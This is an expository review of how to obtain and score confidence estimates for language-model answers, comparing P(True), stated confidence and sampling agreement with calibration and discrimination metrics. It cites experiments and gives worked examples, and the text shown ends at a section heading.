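# Asking a Language Model How Sure It Is: Self-Evaluation and Stated Confidence as Cheap Uncertainty Estimates

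## What a confidence estimate is and how it is scored

A confidence estimate for a language model is a number between 0 and 1 that represents the probability that a particular answer is correct. Language models write wrong answers as fluently as right ones, so the prose alone is a poor guide to correctness. Researchers can obtain the estimate in several ways. The methods that take the least compute involve asking the model whether the answer is true or how confident it is in it. Asking the original question several times and counting how often the answers match takes more compute.

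People use a confidence estimate to decide whether to rely on a single answer, check it or discard it. Without one, they judge answers poorly. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), 301 participants read models' answers with written explanations and estimated how likely each answer was to be right. They overestimated the accuracy of answers with the models' default explanations, and longer explanations raised their confidence even when the extra length did not improve accuracy. The models (GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o) are now old, but the difficulty lies at least partly with the readers.

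How high a confidence estimate must be before the user relies on an answer depends on how much harm an error would do. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes a grading rule that sets this threshold explicitly. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, where t is a threshold between 0 and 1. If an answer has probability c of being right, its expected score is c − (1 − c) · t/(1 − t), which is above zero exactly when c is greater than t. So if an error does as much harm as a right answer does good, the user should rely on any answer with confidence above 50%. If an error does nine times as much harm, the threshold rises to 90%. The rule works only if the estimates match how often the answers are right, so that answers given 90% confidence are right 90% of the time.

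### Why the model's own probabilities are not enough

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it assigns a probability to every token it could write next. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in an answer gives the probability of the answer as a whole:

$$P(\text{answer}) = q_1 \times q_2 \times \cdots \times q_T$$

Here T is the length of the answer in tokens, and each q is the probability the model gave to one token, given the question and the tokens before it. The model computes these probabilities anyway, so they seem to provide a confidence estimate without extra computation. They can serve as one for multiple-choice questions where the model sees the options and replies with a letter, because each possible answer is one token and no two letters mean the same thing. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly)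 Know What They Know*, found that large models gave well-calibrated probabilities in this format, meaning that options given a probability of 80% were right about 80% of the time.

This product of token probabilities works less well as a confidence estimate for open-ended text, because it mixes uncertainty about the facts with uncertainty about the wording, which doesn't matter to the user. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, illustrate this with the capital of France. Suppose a model gives probability 0.5 to "Paris", 0.4 to "It's Paris" and 0.1 to "London". The most likely string has a probability of only 0.5, but the model gives a total probability of 0.9 to Paris being the capital. The difference of 0.4 comes from uncertainty about wording.

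An answer's length also distorts its probability. If every token has probability 0.9, the product is about 0.35 for ten tokens and about 0.12 for twenty. A common remedy is to take the T-th root of the product, where T is the number of tokens. This gives 0.9 in both cases.

Kuhn and colleagues see little theoretical justification for the root and point out that longer answers sometimes really are more uncertain.

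### Base, instruction-tuned and reasoning models

Whether these probabilities can be trusted depends on the model's training. A base model has learned only to predict text, and its training penalises miscalibration. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) explain in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* that a model that puts 70% on answers that are right 60% of the time could lower its training loss by moving some probability to other answers. An instruction-tuned model, the kind used in chat products, is a base model trained further on demonstrations, human preferences or other rewards to act as an assistant. A reasoning model has also learned to write a long chain of reasoning before its answer.

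The further training usually raises accuracy but worsens calibration. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared both versions of six open models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test across 57 subjects. For the smaller Qwen3 model, accuracy rose from 68% to 73%, while the average gap between its probabilities and the observed frequencies grew from 4 to 24 percentage points.

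### Three ways to get a score

P(True) is the probability a model gives to the token "True", or to the option letter that stands for it, when asked whether a proposed answer is correct. It takes one call to generate the answer and a second to judge it. The second call only needs to generate one token, and the score is the probability of "True" or its letter, whichever token the model generates. Because "True" and "False" differ in meaning and not just in phrasing, uncertainty about how to word the original answer largely doesn't affect the score. The method requires a model or provider that exposes token probabilities.

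Stated confidence, also called verbalized confidence, is a number or phrase that the model writes as text, such as "80%" or "fairly sure". If the original prompt asks for it, the model gives it in the same reply as the answer; otherwise it takes another call to the model. It works through any interface that returns text, but base models are bad at it. Wang, Hofweber and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge*, left it out of their comparison of base models after early experiments went poorly. The written number also need not match the token probabilities. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, note that either one can be well calibrated while the other is not.

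Agreement, or self-consistency in the literature, is the share of several sampled answers that match the chosen answer. Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, write it as

$$\text{agreement} = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{i=1}^{K} \mathbf{1}[a_i = \hat{a}]$$

where K is the number of samples, the a's are the sampled answers and â is the most common of them. It takes K calls, and the score is coarse when K is small: five samples allow only steps of one fifth. For open-ended text somebody must also decide which answers match, and semantic entropy, a relative of agreement, does so by grouping the samples according to meaning.

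### Confidence before and after answering

A model can also estimate its chance of success before it answers, which is different from estimating whether a given answer is right. In *CALIBER*, Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) write confidence before answering as P(c = 1 | x), where x is the question and c is 1 if the answer is right. They write confidence in a given answer as P(c = 1 | x, z, ŷ), where z is the reasoning the model has written and ŷ is its answer. Suppose a model gets a question right in six tries out of ten. Before each try, the correct estimate is 0.6. Afterwards, a perfect judge would give 1 to the six right answers and 0 to the four wrong ones.

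Kale (2026), in *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, asked models to state their confidence both before and after answering. For GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on mathematics, the chance that a right answer received higher confidence than a wrong one rose from 0.61 before answering to 0.77 after. Five smaller open models improved much less, from 0.59 to 0.62. On logic questions, the confidence that the two closed models stated before answering was better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Asking afterwards worked better in most of Kale's settings, and it suits users who already have an answer and want to know how confident the model is in it.

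### Calibration and discrimination

A good confidence score has both calibration and discrimination. A score is calibrated if, among all answers given confidence p, a fraction p are right. Similarly, if a weather forecaster is calibrated, it rains on about 30% of the days with a 30% forecast. Discrimination is how well the score ranks right answers above wrong ones, whatever its scale. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, show that a score can have perfect calibration without discrimination. If a model is right 60% of the time and gives every answer a confidence of 0.6, its score is perfectly calibrated but useless for telling which answers are wrong.

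The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error, or ECE. It sorts n answers into M groups, or bins, of similar confidence and averages the gap in each:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n} \, \big|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

Here |Bₘ| is the number of answers in bin m, acc is their accuracy, and conf is their average confidence. An ECE of zero is perfect. The result depends on where the researcher sets the bin boundaries, because overconfident and underconfident answers in the same bin cancel out. A model can also get an ECE near zero by giving its average accuracy as its confidence in every answer.

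The Brier score avoids that trap. It is the mean squared difference between the confidence pᵢ and the outcome cᵢ, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} (p_i - c_i)^2$$

A lower Brier score is better, and saying 50% every time scores 0.25. If an answer is right with probability q, the expected penalty for giving it confidence p is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p². This is smallest at p = q, so a model does best by reporting its honest estimate of q. The score is a fair overall measure because it reflects both calibration and discrimination, but it doesn't show which of the two is responsible for a poor result.

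AUROC measures discrimination alone. Take one right answer and one wrong answer at random; AUROC is the chance that the right one has the higher score s, with half credit for a tie:

$$\text{AUROC} = \Pr(s^+ > s^-) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(s^+ = s^-)$$

A random ranking scores 0.5 on average and a perfect ranking scores 1. The half credit for ties matters for stated confidence because the values often cluster at a few high numbers, so many are tied.

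Developers seldom report any of these three measures, though all three require only a confidence for each answer and whether the answer was right, which most benchmarks could supply. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed the public documents for nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results.

### A worked example

Two models each answer ten questions and get seven right. Model A states 90% confidence in every answer. Model B states 90% confidence in seven answers, six of which are right, and 40% in the other three, one of which is right.

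All of A's answers fall into one bin, with confidence 0.9 and accuracy 0.7, so its ECE is 0.20. Its Brier score is (7 × 0.01 + 3 × 0.81)/10 = 0.25, the same as if it had stated 50% for every answer. Every pair of a right and a wrong answer is tied in confidence, so its AUROC is 0.5.

In B's upper bin the gap is 0.9 − 6/7, about 0.043, and in its lower bin it is 0.4 − 1/3, about 0.067. Weighting these gaps by 0.7 and 0.3 gives an ECE of 0.05. The Brier score is (6 × 0.01 + 0.81 + 0.36 + 2 × 0.16)/10 = 0.155. For AUROC, there are 7 × 3 = 21 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer has the higher confidence in 12 pairs, which match the six right answers at 90% with the two wrong ones at 40%. Eight pairs tie and count half each, and in the remaining pair the wrong answer has the higher confidence. The AUROC is therefore (12 + 4)/21, or about 0.76.

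Replacing each of A's 90% confidence estimates with 70% lowers its ECE to zero and its Brier score to 0.21. Its AUROC stays at 0.5, because ten equal numbers remain equal after any rescaling. The last column of the table applies the grading rule from *Why Language Models Hallucinate* with t = 0.75, so a wrong answer loses 3 points and the user relies only on answers with confidence above 75%.

| | ECE | Brier score | AUROC | Points |
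|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A (90% throughout) | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.5 | −2 |
| Model A rescaled (70% throughout) | 0 | 0.21 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Model B (90% or 40%) | 0.05 | 0.155 | 0.76 | 3 |

Rescaling spares A's user a loss, since at 70% the user discards everything. Only B's ranking earns any points.

The same holds for real systems. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) reported that temperature scaling, which adjusts a network's probabilities with a single number, was often the most effective fix for miscalibration. *EpiCaR* (2026) notes that AUROC does not change under such an adjustment. This is a reason to give discrimination more weight when choosing a method, and Del and colleagues judge their scores by AUROC partly because stated confidence is so often on the wrong scale. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense disagree and call AUROC less useful in deployment. Their view makes sense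 for a user with a single answer, who lacks the set of similar questions with known answers that rescaling requires. Discrimination matters more for a company that runs thousands of similar queries and can check a few hundred of them.

### Selective answering

Such a company can put the score to work by showing only the answers above a threshold and withholding the rest. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, describe the bargain with two quantities. Coverage is the share of questions the system still answers, and selective risk is the error rate among those:

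$$\text{coverage} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} g_i \qquad \text{selective risk} = \frac{\sum_i g_i (1 - c_i)}{\sum_i g_i}$$

where gᵢ is 1 if the confidence reaches the threshold and 0 otherwise. With a threshold of 50%, Model B keeps seven answers out of ten and its error rate falls from 30% to 14%, at the price of one right answer withheld. Model A can keep everything or nothing. Sliding the threshold from one end to the other traces a risk-coverage curve, and the curve depends only on how the score ranks the answers.

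Filtering out errors with a confidence estimate can discard many right answers, even when its AUROC is a respectable-sounding 0.8. Yona and colleagues found that published AUROCs for factual questions clustered between 0.70 and 0.85. They then simulated a well-calibrated model with a 25% error rate and an AUROC of 0.71. Cutting its error rate to 5% meant discarding 52% of its right answers. At an AUROC of 0.85 the loss was about 28%, and it fell below 5% only at 0.95 or higher. The exact losses depend on the simulated scores, and the published range comes largely from models such as GPT-4 and LLaMA 2, so current systems may do better.

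### Where the three positions part

Researchers who favour P(True) rely on Kadavath and colleagues' finding that models can judge their own answers, and that larger models do this better. A probability also varies more finely than a written percentage. Others favour stated confidence because it needs only text and, for instruction-tuned models, is sometimes better calibrated than the raw probabilities. Advocates of sampling prefer to measure how much a model's answers vary instead of asking the model to judge them. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, found that their sampling method ranked answers better than P(True) did, though it cannot catch a mistake that the model repeats every time.

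Supporters of the three positions disagree first about whether sampling ranks answers enough better to justify several times the computation, especially in reasoning models, where every sample is long. They also disagree about how much a score shifts when the prompt changes, and whether a stated number reflects something inside the model that tracks correctness or only how hard the question looks. The overconfidence of instruction-tuned models matters to all three positions. If only the scale of the scores is wrong, rescaling can correct it, and methods that need little computation remain attractive. If the scores also differ less between right and wrong answers, users will need more samples or further training.

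## Asking whether the answer is true and reading the probability

One reason to use P(True) is that judging an answer can be easier than producing one. Finding the factors of 8,633 takes many trial divisions, but confirming that 89 × 97 = 8,633 takes one multiplication. A model that fails at the first task may succeed at the second, so a separate check can add information that the answer's own probability lacks. The advantage should be smaller for recalled facts, because a model that has learned the wrong birth year for a painter will rely on the same wrong year when it checks its answer.

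P(True) also varies more finely than a written score. Alves and Vermeersch (2026), in *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, had a two-billion-parameter model score 10,705 of its own answers in writing. The model used only 8 distinct values when it wrote the score together with the answer, and 13 when it scored the answer in a separate call. With so few values, a user can adjust a threshold only in large jumps.

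### The prompt and the formula

Kadavath and colleagues set out the procedure that later work adapts:

1. Put the question to the model and sample an answer.
2. Write a second prompt that repeats the question, gives the sampled text as the "Proposed Answer" and offers two options, "(A) True" and "(B) False".
3. End this prompt with "The proposed answer is:", so that the natural continuation is one of the two options.
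4. Read the probabilities that the model assigns to the two options at that point.

Many later versions drop the letters and ask for the word "True" or "False" directly. They also normalise the result, as *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) does:

$$P(\text{True}) = \frac{q_{\text{True}}}{q_{\text{True}} + q_{\text{False}}}$$

where each q is the probability of that word as the next token. Normalising matters because the model also gives some probability to tokens that are neither verdict. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), which applies the same correction to multiple-choice letters, lists spaces, punctuation and the opening words of a chain of reasoning among them. Suppose "True" gets 0.45, "False" gets 0.15 and other tokens share the remaining 0.40. The raw 0.45 looks like doubt, although the model favours "True" by three to one. The normalised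 score is 0.75.

The ratio becomes unreliable when almost all the probability goes to tokens other than the two words. Probabilities of 0.0003 and 0.0001 also give 0.75, but the model would almost always have written something else. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* therefore excludes replies in which neither word is among the top predicted tokens.

Spelling causes a further complication. To a model, "True", "true" and " True" with a leading space are different tokens with separate probabilities. Phalod (2026), in *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, adds up the variants on each side:

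$$P(\text{True}) = \frac{\sum_{v \in \mathcal{T}} q_v}{\sum_{v \in \mathcal{T}} q_v + \sum_{v \in \mathcal{F}} q_v}$$

where 𝒯 is the set of tokens that spell "True" and ℱ the set that spell "False". Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation*, keep only the most probable variant on each side. The choice can reverse the verdict. If "True" has probability 0.30, " True" has 0.25 and "False" has 0.35, the sum gives 0.55/0.90, or 0.61, and the maximum gives 0.30/0.65, or 0.46. Splits this even are less likely if the prompt settles whether a space comes next, and Phalod ends the prompt with a space for that reason.

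Reasoning models need more care because their first token normally starts a chain of reasoning instead of giving a verdict. Yeom and colleagues tested this with Qwen3-8B, whose prompt format has a switch for reasoning. They read P(True) for the same 34,560 answers with the switch off and then on, without letting the model write any reasoning. Turning the switch on lowered the median score from 1.00 to 0.52 and AUROC from 0.86 to 0.57, close to chance. ECE improved from 0.24 to 0.14, so a developer who looked only at calibration would have preferred the setting that barely separated correct answers from incorrect ones.

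One remedy is to let the model write its whole reply, then search for "True" or "False" and read the probability at that point. Smith and Ferrie (2026), in *Is model self-assessment enough for diverse LVLM ensembles?*, include this search among 34 ways of scoring answers from models that take both images and text, but they still found that P(True) had trouble with reasoning models. The resulting scores may also distinguish less finely between levels of confidence, because a long chain of reasoning can settle the verdict before the model writes it and push the word's probability close to 1.

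### The first experiments

Kadavath and colleagues worked with base models of four sizes, from 800 million to 52 billion parameters. Their five main tasks were answering trivia questions (TriviaQA), predicting the last word of a passage (LAMBADA), arithmetic, solving school math word problems (GSM8K) and writing short Python functions (HumanEval).

They began with answers that the models had not written. For each question in existing multiple-choice tests, they took the right option and one random wrong option, and asked the models whether each was true. The 52-billion-parameter model was well calibrated on these, apart from some overconfidence at probabilities near 0 and 1.

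The models' own answers were harder for them to judge. A wrong answer sampled from a model is usually plausible to that model, while a random wrong option may be absurd. Consistent with this, models of every size could more easily tell right answers from wrong ones when the answers came from a smaller model.

When the prompt included six solved examples that the researchers had written but none from the task, P(True) for the models' own answers was poorly calibrated and typically lay near 50%. The largest model's scores still separated right answers from wrong ones noticeably, so the problem was mainly their scale. Twenty examples from the same task brought the scores much closer to the observed frequency of correct answers, but improved AUROC less. However, someone has to collect those twenty questions and check the answers.

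Kadavath and colleagues then kept only the answers with P(True) above 0.5. These were right substantially more often than the full set, and the gap grew with model size. They concluded that models improve faster at checking answers than at producing them. This is the best early evidence for the method, but it comes from base models. Kadavath and colleagues warned that models with further training might be less well calibrated.

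The strongest results required the model to generate five full answers to the question before the check. The model then saw all five in the prompt as "brainstormed ideas", along with twenty solved examples, and judged one of the five. The extra samples helped a lot on tasks with short answers and less on GSM8K and HumanEval, where answers are long. A model that sees "Thomas Jefferson" twice among five ideas can also count the repetitions, so this variant combines P(True) with agreement among samples, and its success doesn't show how well a single check would do.

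Showing other candidate answers also helped an instruction-tuned model judge its answers, but it made the model more overconfident. Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers*, tested Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct on factual questions with one right answer each. Adding candidate answers to the prompt raised the AUROC of P(True) from 0.73 to 0.76. It also raised the average score from 79% to 88%, although only 48% of the answers were right.

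### Scores that crowd near 1

In that experiment the scores were much too high, whereas the base models' scores had clustered near 50%. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026), a benchmark of scientific questions, reports an extreme case in which many models gave almost every answer a P(True) near 1.0, and the calibration plots showed no meaningful relation between the score and correctness. The score's fine resolution is of little use if few answers receive values in the middle of the scale.

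P(True) can still rank answers well when many scores are close to 1. In Yeom and colleagues' test, Qwen3-8B with reasoning switched off had a median P(True) that rounded to 1.00, yet its AUROC was 0.86. The scores still differed, either in later decimals or because a minority of answers scored lower. A calibration plot groups similar scores, so it can hide the ordering of values such as 0.99 and 0.9999. A developer should compute AUROC from the unrounded values before discarding P(True) as saturated.

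### P(IK), a forecast before answering

Kadavath and colleagues also trained models to predict, before writing anything, whether they would answer a question correctly. They called this forecast P(IK), for "I know". For each training question they sampled 30 answers and checked them. If 20 were right, the question went into the training data 20 times with the label "I know" and 10 times with the label "I don't know". The model therefore learned to predict its success rate on the question, which is two thirds in this example.

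The forecast came from a value head, a small extra output computed from the model's internal state at the last token of the question. Training updated both the head and the rest of the model. The trained model can make a forecast in one pass over the question, without generating an answer, but the training requires access to the model's weights and a large set of questions with known answers.

The forecasts worked well on the kind of question used in training but less consistently on others. The table gives AUROC for the 52-billion-parameter model, first after training on TriviaQA alone and then after training on the first four tasks listed. GSM8K was in neither training set.

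| Test task | Trained on TriviaQA | Trained on four tasks |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.864 | 0.873 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 |
| LAMBADA | 0.606 | 0.853 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 |
| GSM8K | 0.624 | 0.752 |

Arithmetic was the exception, perhaps because long multiplications look harder than short sums regardless of the training data. On LAMBADA, the model trained on trivia gave low forecasts for nearly everything. Its Brier score was 0.431, worse than the 0.25 it would have received by always forecasting 50%.

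P(IK) did change sensibly with information in the prompt. When asked which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013, the model estimated an 18% chance that it knew the answer. Placing a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question raised the forecast to 78%, although the training had included no such articles. Correct hints also raised the forecasts for mathematics problems, but misleading hints partly fooled the model.

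A forecast of this kind could just measure how hard a question looks to any model. To test this, Kadavath and colleagues trained two models of the same size on different text and selected the trivia questions that only one of them answered correctly. Model A's average forecast was 0.46 on the questions that only A got right and 0.41 on those that only B got right. Model B's averages were 0.48 on its own questions and 0.41 on A's. Difficulty alone would have moved both models' forecasts in the same direction, so the forecasts contained some information about the particular model. But the gap is small, about six points, and an average forecast of 0.41 on questions the model gets wrong is a weak warning of error.

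Alves and Vermeersch use a related technique after the model has answered. They leave the model unchanged and fit a linear classifier with 2,305 parameters to its internal state at the end of the answer. The classifier's AUROC was about 0.88, compared with 0.80 for the answer's average token log-probability, and the model's written scores did worst. Over 98% of the test questions were about information in a supplied passage. On the other 164, which concerned common misconceptions, the classifier scored 0.62 and a written self-judgement 0.66, but this difference is not meaningful with so few questions. As with P(IK), the result is mainly evidence about questions that resemble the training data.

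### When a check beats the answer's own likelihood

A second call to the model is worthwhile only if it ranks answers better than the answer's own token probabilities, which require no extra computation. Phalod tested this on two multiple-choice benchmarks: ARC-Challenge, which consists of difficult school science questions, and TruthfulQA, whose wrong options are common misconceptions. Five open models with 1.1 to 8 billion parameters first chose an answer and then judged it as true or false.

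The comparison used two versions of likelihood, one that averages the log-probabilities of the tokens in each option and one that sums them. In both versions, the results become probabilities that add up to 1 across the options, and the highest is the confidence score. The table shows AUROC.

| Model | ARC: average | ARC: sum | ARC: P(True) | TruthfulQA: average | TruthfulQA: sum | TruthfulQA: P(True) |
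|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B | 0.555 | 0.753 | 0.886 | 0.593 | 0.742 | 0.667 |
| Qwen-1.5B | 0.557 | 0.693 | 0.765 | 0.611 | 0.634 | 0.548 |
| Phi-2 | 0.547 | 0.693 | 0.759 | 0.590 | 0.659 | 0.608 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 0.511 | 0.533 | 0.463 | 0.614 | 0.578 | 0.494 |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 0.484 | 0.537 | 0.525 | 0.562 | 0.503 | 0.363 |

On ARC-Challenge, P(True) ranked answers best for three of the five models. The other two got only 28% of the questions right, close to chance with four options, so they had little information for checking their answers. With errors limited to 10%, Qwen-7B could keep 46% of its answers using P(True), compared with 33% using the summed likelihood and 1% using the average.

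On TruthfulQA, P(True) did worse than the summed likelihood for every model. TinyLlama's AUROC of 0.363 is well below chance, so its P(True) scores were usually higher for wrong answers than for right ones. Phalod suggests that a model's self-evaluation may detect shaky reasoning but miss familiar falsehoods. This fits the contrast between checking a calculation and checking a recalled fact, but the two benchmarks differ in many ways, and the experiment does not isolate the cause.

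P(True) and the summed likelihood were not scored on the same answers. P(True) judged the answers that the averaged likelihood had picked, while the summed likelihood picked its own. This probably explains an odd result for Phi-2 on ARC-Challenge. P(True) had the higher AUROC, yet when the model kept 80% of its answers, 39% of them were wrong with P(True) and 33% with the summed likelihood. A system that starts with more correct answers can have fewer errors among those it keeps, even if it ranks them slightly worse.

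Model size does not explain the pattern, since DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B is slightly larger than Qwen-7B but did far worse at checking its own answers. It is a reasoning model that had to judge its answers immediately, and the drop that Yeom and colleagues saw in Qwen3-8B suggests that this may have hurt its performance. Good ranking also did not guarantee good calibration. On ARC-Challenge, Qwen-7B had a much better AUROC with P(True) than with the averaged likelihood, but a worse ECE (0.24 versus 0.17).

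Phalod's models chose from fixed options. The evidence that a second call helps is weaker when models write their own short answers. Wang and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.73 for P(True) with Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, against 0.81 for a score based on the average log-probability of the answer's tokens. Sampling also ranked answers better than P(True) in their tests and in Farquhar and colleagues'. Anyone with access to token probabilities should start with the answer's likelihood, and add P(True) only if it ranks a set of graded answers better than the likelihood does.

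P(True) has an advantage in principle on questions with several right answers. If a question asks for any country on the Danube, a model that knows the subject well will vary its answers, which lowers both the likelihood of each answer and the agreement between them. With P(True), the model judges a single answer and doesn't have to choose among the right ones. Wang and colleagues found that accuracy rose from 48% on questions with one right answer to 62% on questions with six, while average agreement fell from 51% to 36% and average P(True) only from 79% to 75%. P(True) still ranked answers less well than agreement did, with an AUROC of 0.67 against 0.75 on a mixture of questions with one, two, four or six right answers.

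### The language of the check

The question, the answer and the instruction asking for a verdict can each be in a different language. A company might, for example, use one English checking prompt for customers who write in Hindi. Yeom and colleagues varied the three languages separately across English, French, Chinese, Japanese, Korean and Hindi. They tested ten instruction-tuned models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on three sets of questions: TriviaQA, a multilingual version of MMLU, and LSQA, which asks about facts tied to particular languages and cultures. They kept each answer the same while changing the language of the check, so any change in the score came from the check.

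They kept the words "True" and "False" in English throughout. In French, Japanese, Korean and Hindi, most of the models split at least one of the translated words into several tokens. The first token's probability would then cover only a fragment of the word, often a single letter in French.

On average, changing the language of the check changed AUROC by at most 0.02 and ECE by up to 0.04. French instructions gave the lowest calibration error on all three datasets, and Korean or Chinese instructions gave the highest. When the requested answer language matched that of the question or the check, AUROC rose by 0.02 to 0.03 on TriviaQA and LSQA and by much less on MMLU, but calibration did not improve reliably.

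Individual scores can change much more than these averages show. One model correctly answered in French that the Great Fire of London lasted from 2 to 6 September 1666. P(True) was 1.00 when the instruction to check the answer was in English or French, 0.18 in Korean, 0.03 in Japanese, 0.0001 in Chinese and practically zero in Hindi. Yeom and colleagues picked this case because it had the widest range among 109 that human reviewers had verified, so it is not typical. But it shows that a fixed threshold can accept or reject the same correct answer depending on the language of the instruction.

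The language of the check also affects how models rank. Llama-3.2-3B had the second-lowest calibration error of the ten models when everything was in English, but fell to ninth when only the check was in the other five languages. A developer who chooses a model for its calibration in English may therefore choose badly for a multilingual product. Rewording the check within English usually made less difference in Phalod's tests. A new opening sentence changed AUROC by 0.03 or less in nine of ten combinations of model and benchmark, but by 0.07 for Qwen-1.5B on TruthfulQA.

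### When the service hides token probabilities

All of this assumes that the user can read the probabilities. Many commercial services return only text, and Alves and Vermeersch cite this as a reason to look for other scores. Without probabilities, the user can repeat the true-or-false question and count the share of "True" replies:

$$\hat{P}(\text{True}) = \frac{\text{number of "True" replies}}{n}$$

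where n is the number of repeated checks. The calls must sample with some randomness, since otherwise the model would give the same verdict each time. Like agreement, the estimate is coarse when n is small, and it is also noisy. If the underlying probability is 0.8, ten calls give a standard error of about 0.13.

Sampling noise matters most when many scores are close to 1. If two answers have underlying probabilities of 0.99 and 0.999, twenty calls will all return "True" 82% of the time for the first and 98% of the time for the second. The two answers will therefore usually tie, although reading the probability directly would have ranked them.

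Wang and colleagues measured the loss with Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, for which they could use both methods. On questions with one right answer, AUROC was 0.73 with the probability read directly and 0.68 with repeated calls. Adding candidate answers to the prompt raised the AUROC for direct reading to 0.76 but lowered it for repeated calls to 0.63. One would expect this larger loss, because the candidates had pushed the average score up to 88%.

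The model writes only one word in each repeated check, but the service still has to process the question and answer every time unless it can reuse earlier computation. The user therefore pays for several calls and gets a coarse score, losing both practical advantages of P(True).

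## Asking the model to state its confidence

A user who receives only text can avoid those repeated calls by asking the model to state its confidence, which adds only a few tokens to the reply. *On Verbalized Confidence Scores for LLMs* recommends this method because it adds little overhead and works with any model, but in its benchmark the reliability of the scores depended strongly on how the user asked for them.

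Stated confidence also applies to an answer's meaning rather than its wording. *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example "Chocolate milk comes from brown cows". Each word follows naturally from the ones before it, so the sentence can have high token probabilities even though it is false. P(True) also depends on meaning, but measuring it precisely requires token probabilities.

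In a long reply, the model can state its confidence in each claim. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, had DeepSeek Flash write five claims about each of 20 people, with a confidence for each claim. Another model checked the claims against Wikipedia, and the researchers reviewed every claim it marked as contradicted. Average confidence was 92% for the 83 claims that the articles supported and 83% for the five that they contradicted. Five errors are too few to measure well how reliably confidence ranks supported claims above contradicted ones. But using agreement instead would require a developer to sample several biographies and match up their claims.

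### The main prompts

Most later work uses prompts from Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, or from Xiong and colleagues.

| Prompt | What the model has to write | Calls |
|---|---|---|
| Answer and number together | Its best guess and the probability that the guess is right | 1 |
| Number in a second turn | Its best guess, then the probability when the user asks for it in the same conversation | 2 |
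| Several guesses | Its k best guesses with a probability for each; the most probable one becomes the answer | 1 |
| Verbal categories | Its best guess and a phrase from a fixed list, such as "Almost certain" or "Likely" | 1 |
| Fresh session | Its best guess, then, in a new conversation that shows the question and the answer, how likely that answer is to be right | 2 |
| Confidence by step | Its reasoning in steps with a confidence for each, then the answer | 1 |

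The prompt usually specifies the format too, so that a program can find the number. For multiple-choice questions, *Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) asks for a letter and a whole number from 0 to 100 in a machine-readable format. Its prompt also explains that 100 means certainty, 50 a coin flip and 25 a random guess among four options. A model that wasn't told what 25 means might use 50 for a pure guess.

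Asking for several guesses should reduce overconfidence because the probabilities of competing answers can't add up to more than 100%. A model that gives its second guess 30% can give its first at most 70%. Tian and colleagues took the idea from psychology research showing that people become less overconfident after considering alternatives. The drawback is that the model lists its guesses without reasoning first. Xiong and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 correctly answered 23% of the school math problems in GSM8K with this prompt and 80% when it reasoned step by step.

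Phrases such as "Almost certain" have to be converted into numbers, and Tian and colleagues tried two ways of doing this. The first used a survey in which 123 people said what probability each phrase suggested to them. The second used the model's own record on questions with known answers. If 70% of the answers it called "Almost certain" were right, the phrase became 0.7. This second method is a form of rescaling, so comparing its results with those of raw numbers is unfair.

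Xiong and colleagues included the fresh session because people often find mistakes in other people's work more easily than in their own. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found a related effect in six open models, which were up to 26% more confident in their own answers than in identical answers from the user. A developer can use this by putting the model's answer into the user's message before asking for its confidence, which improved calibration by up to 26% without retraining.

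For confidence by step, Xiong and colleagues multiply the numbers:

$$C = \prod_{i=1}^{n} C_i$$

where Cᵢ is the stated confidence in step i and n is the number of steps. Ten steps at 95% give an overall confidence of 60%, so the formula lowers the score of long solutions even when the model sounds sure of every step. It also assumes that one wrong step ruins the answer. Compared with a single number after step-by-step reasoning, this prompt raised GPT-3.5's AUROC on questions about dates from 0.57 to 0.72. On GSM8K it raised AUROC only from 0.55 to 0.60, and ECE worsened from 0.10 to 0.22.

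### The early case for stated numbers

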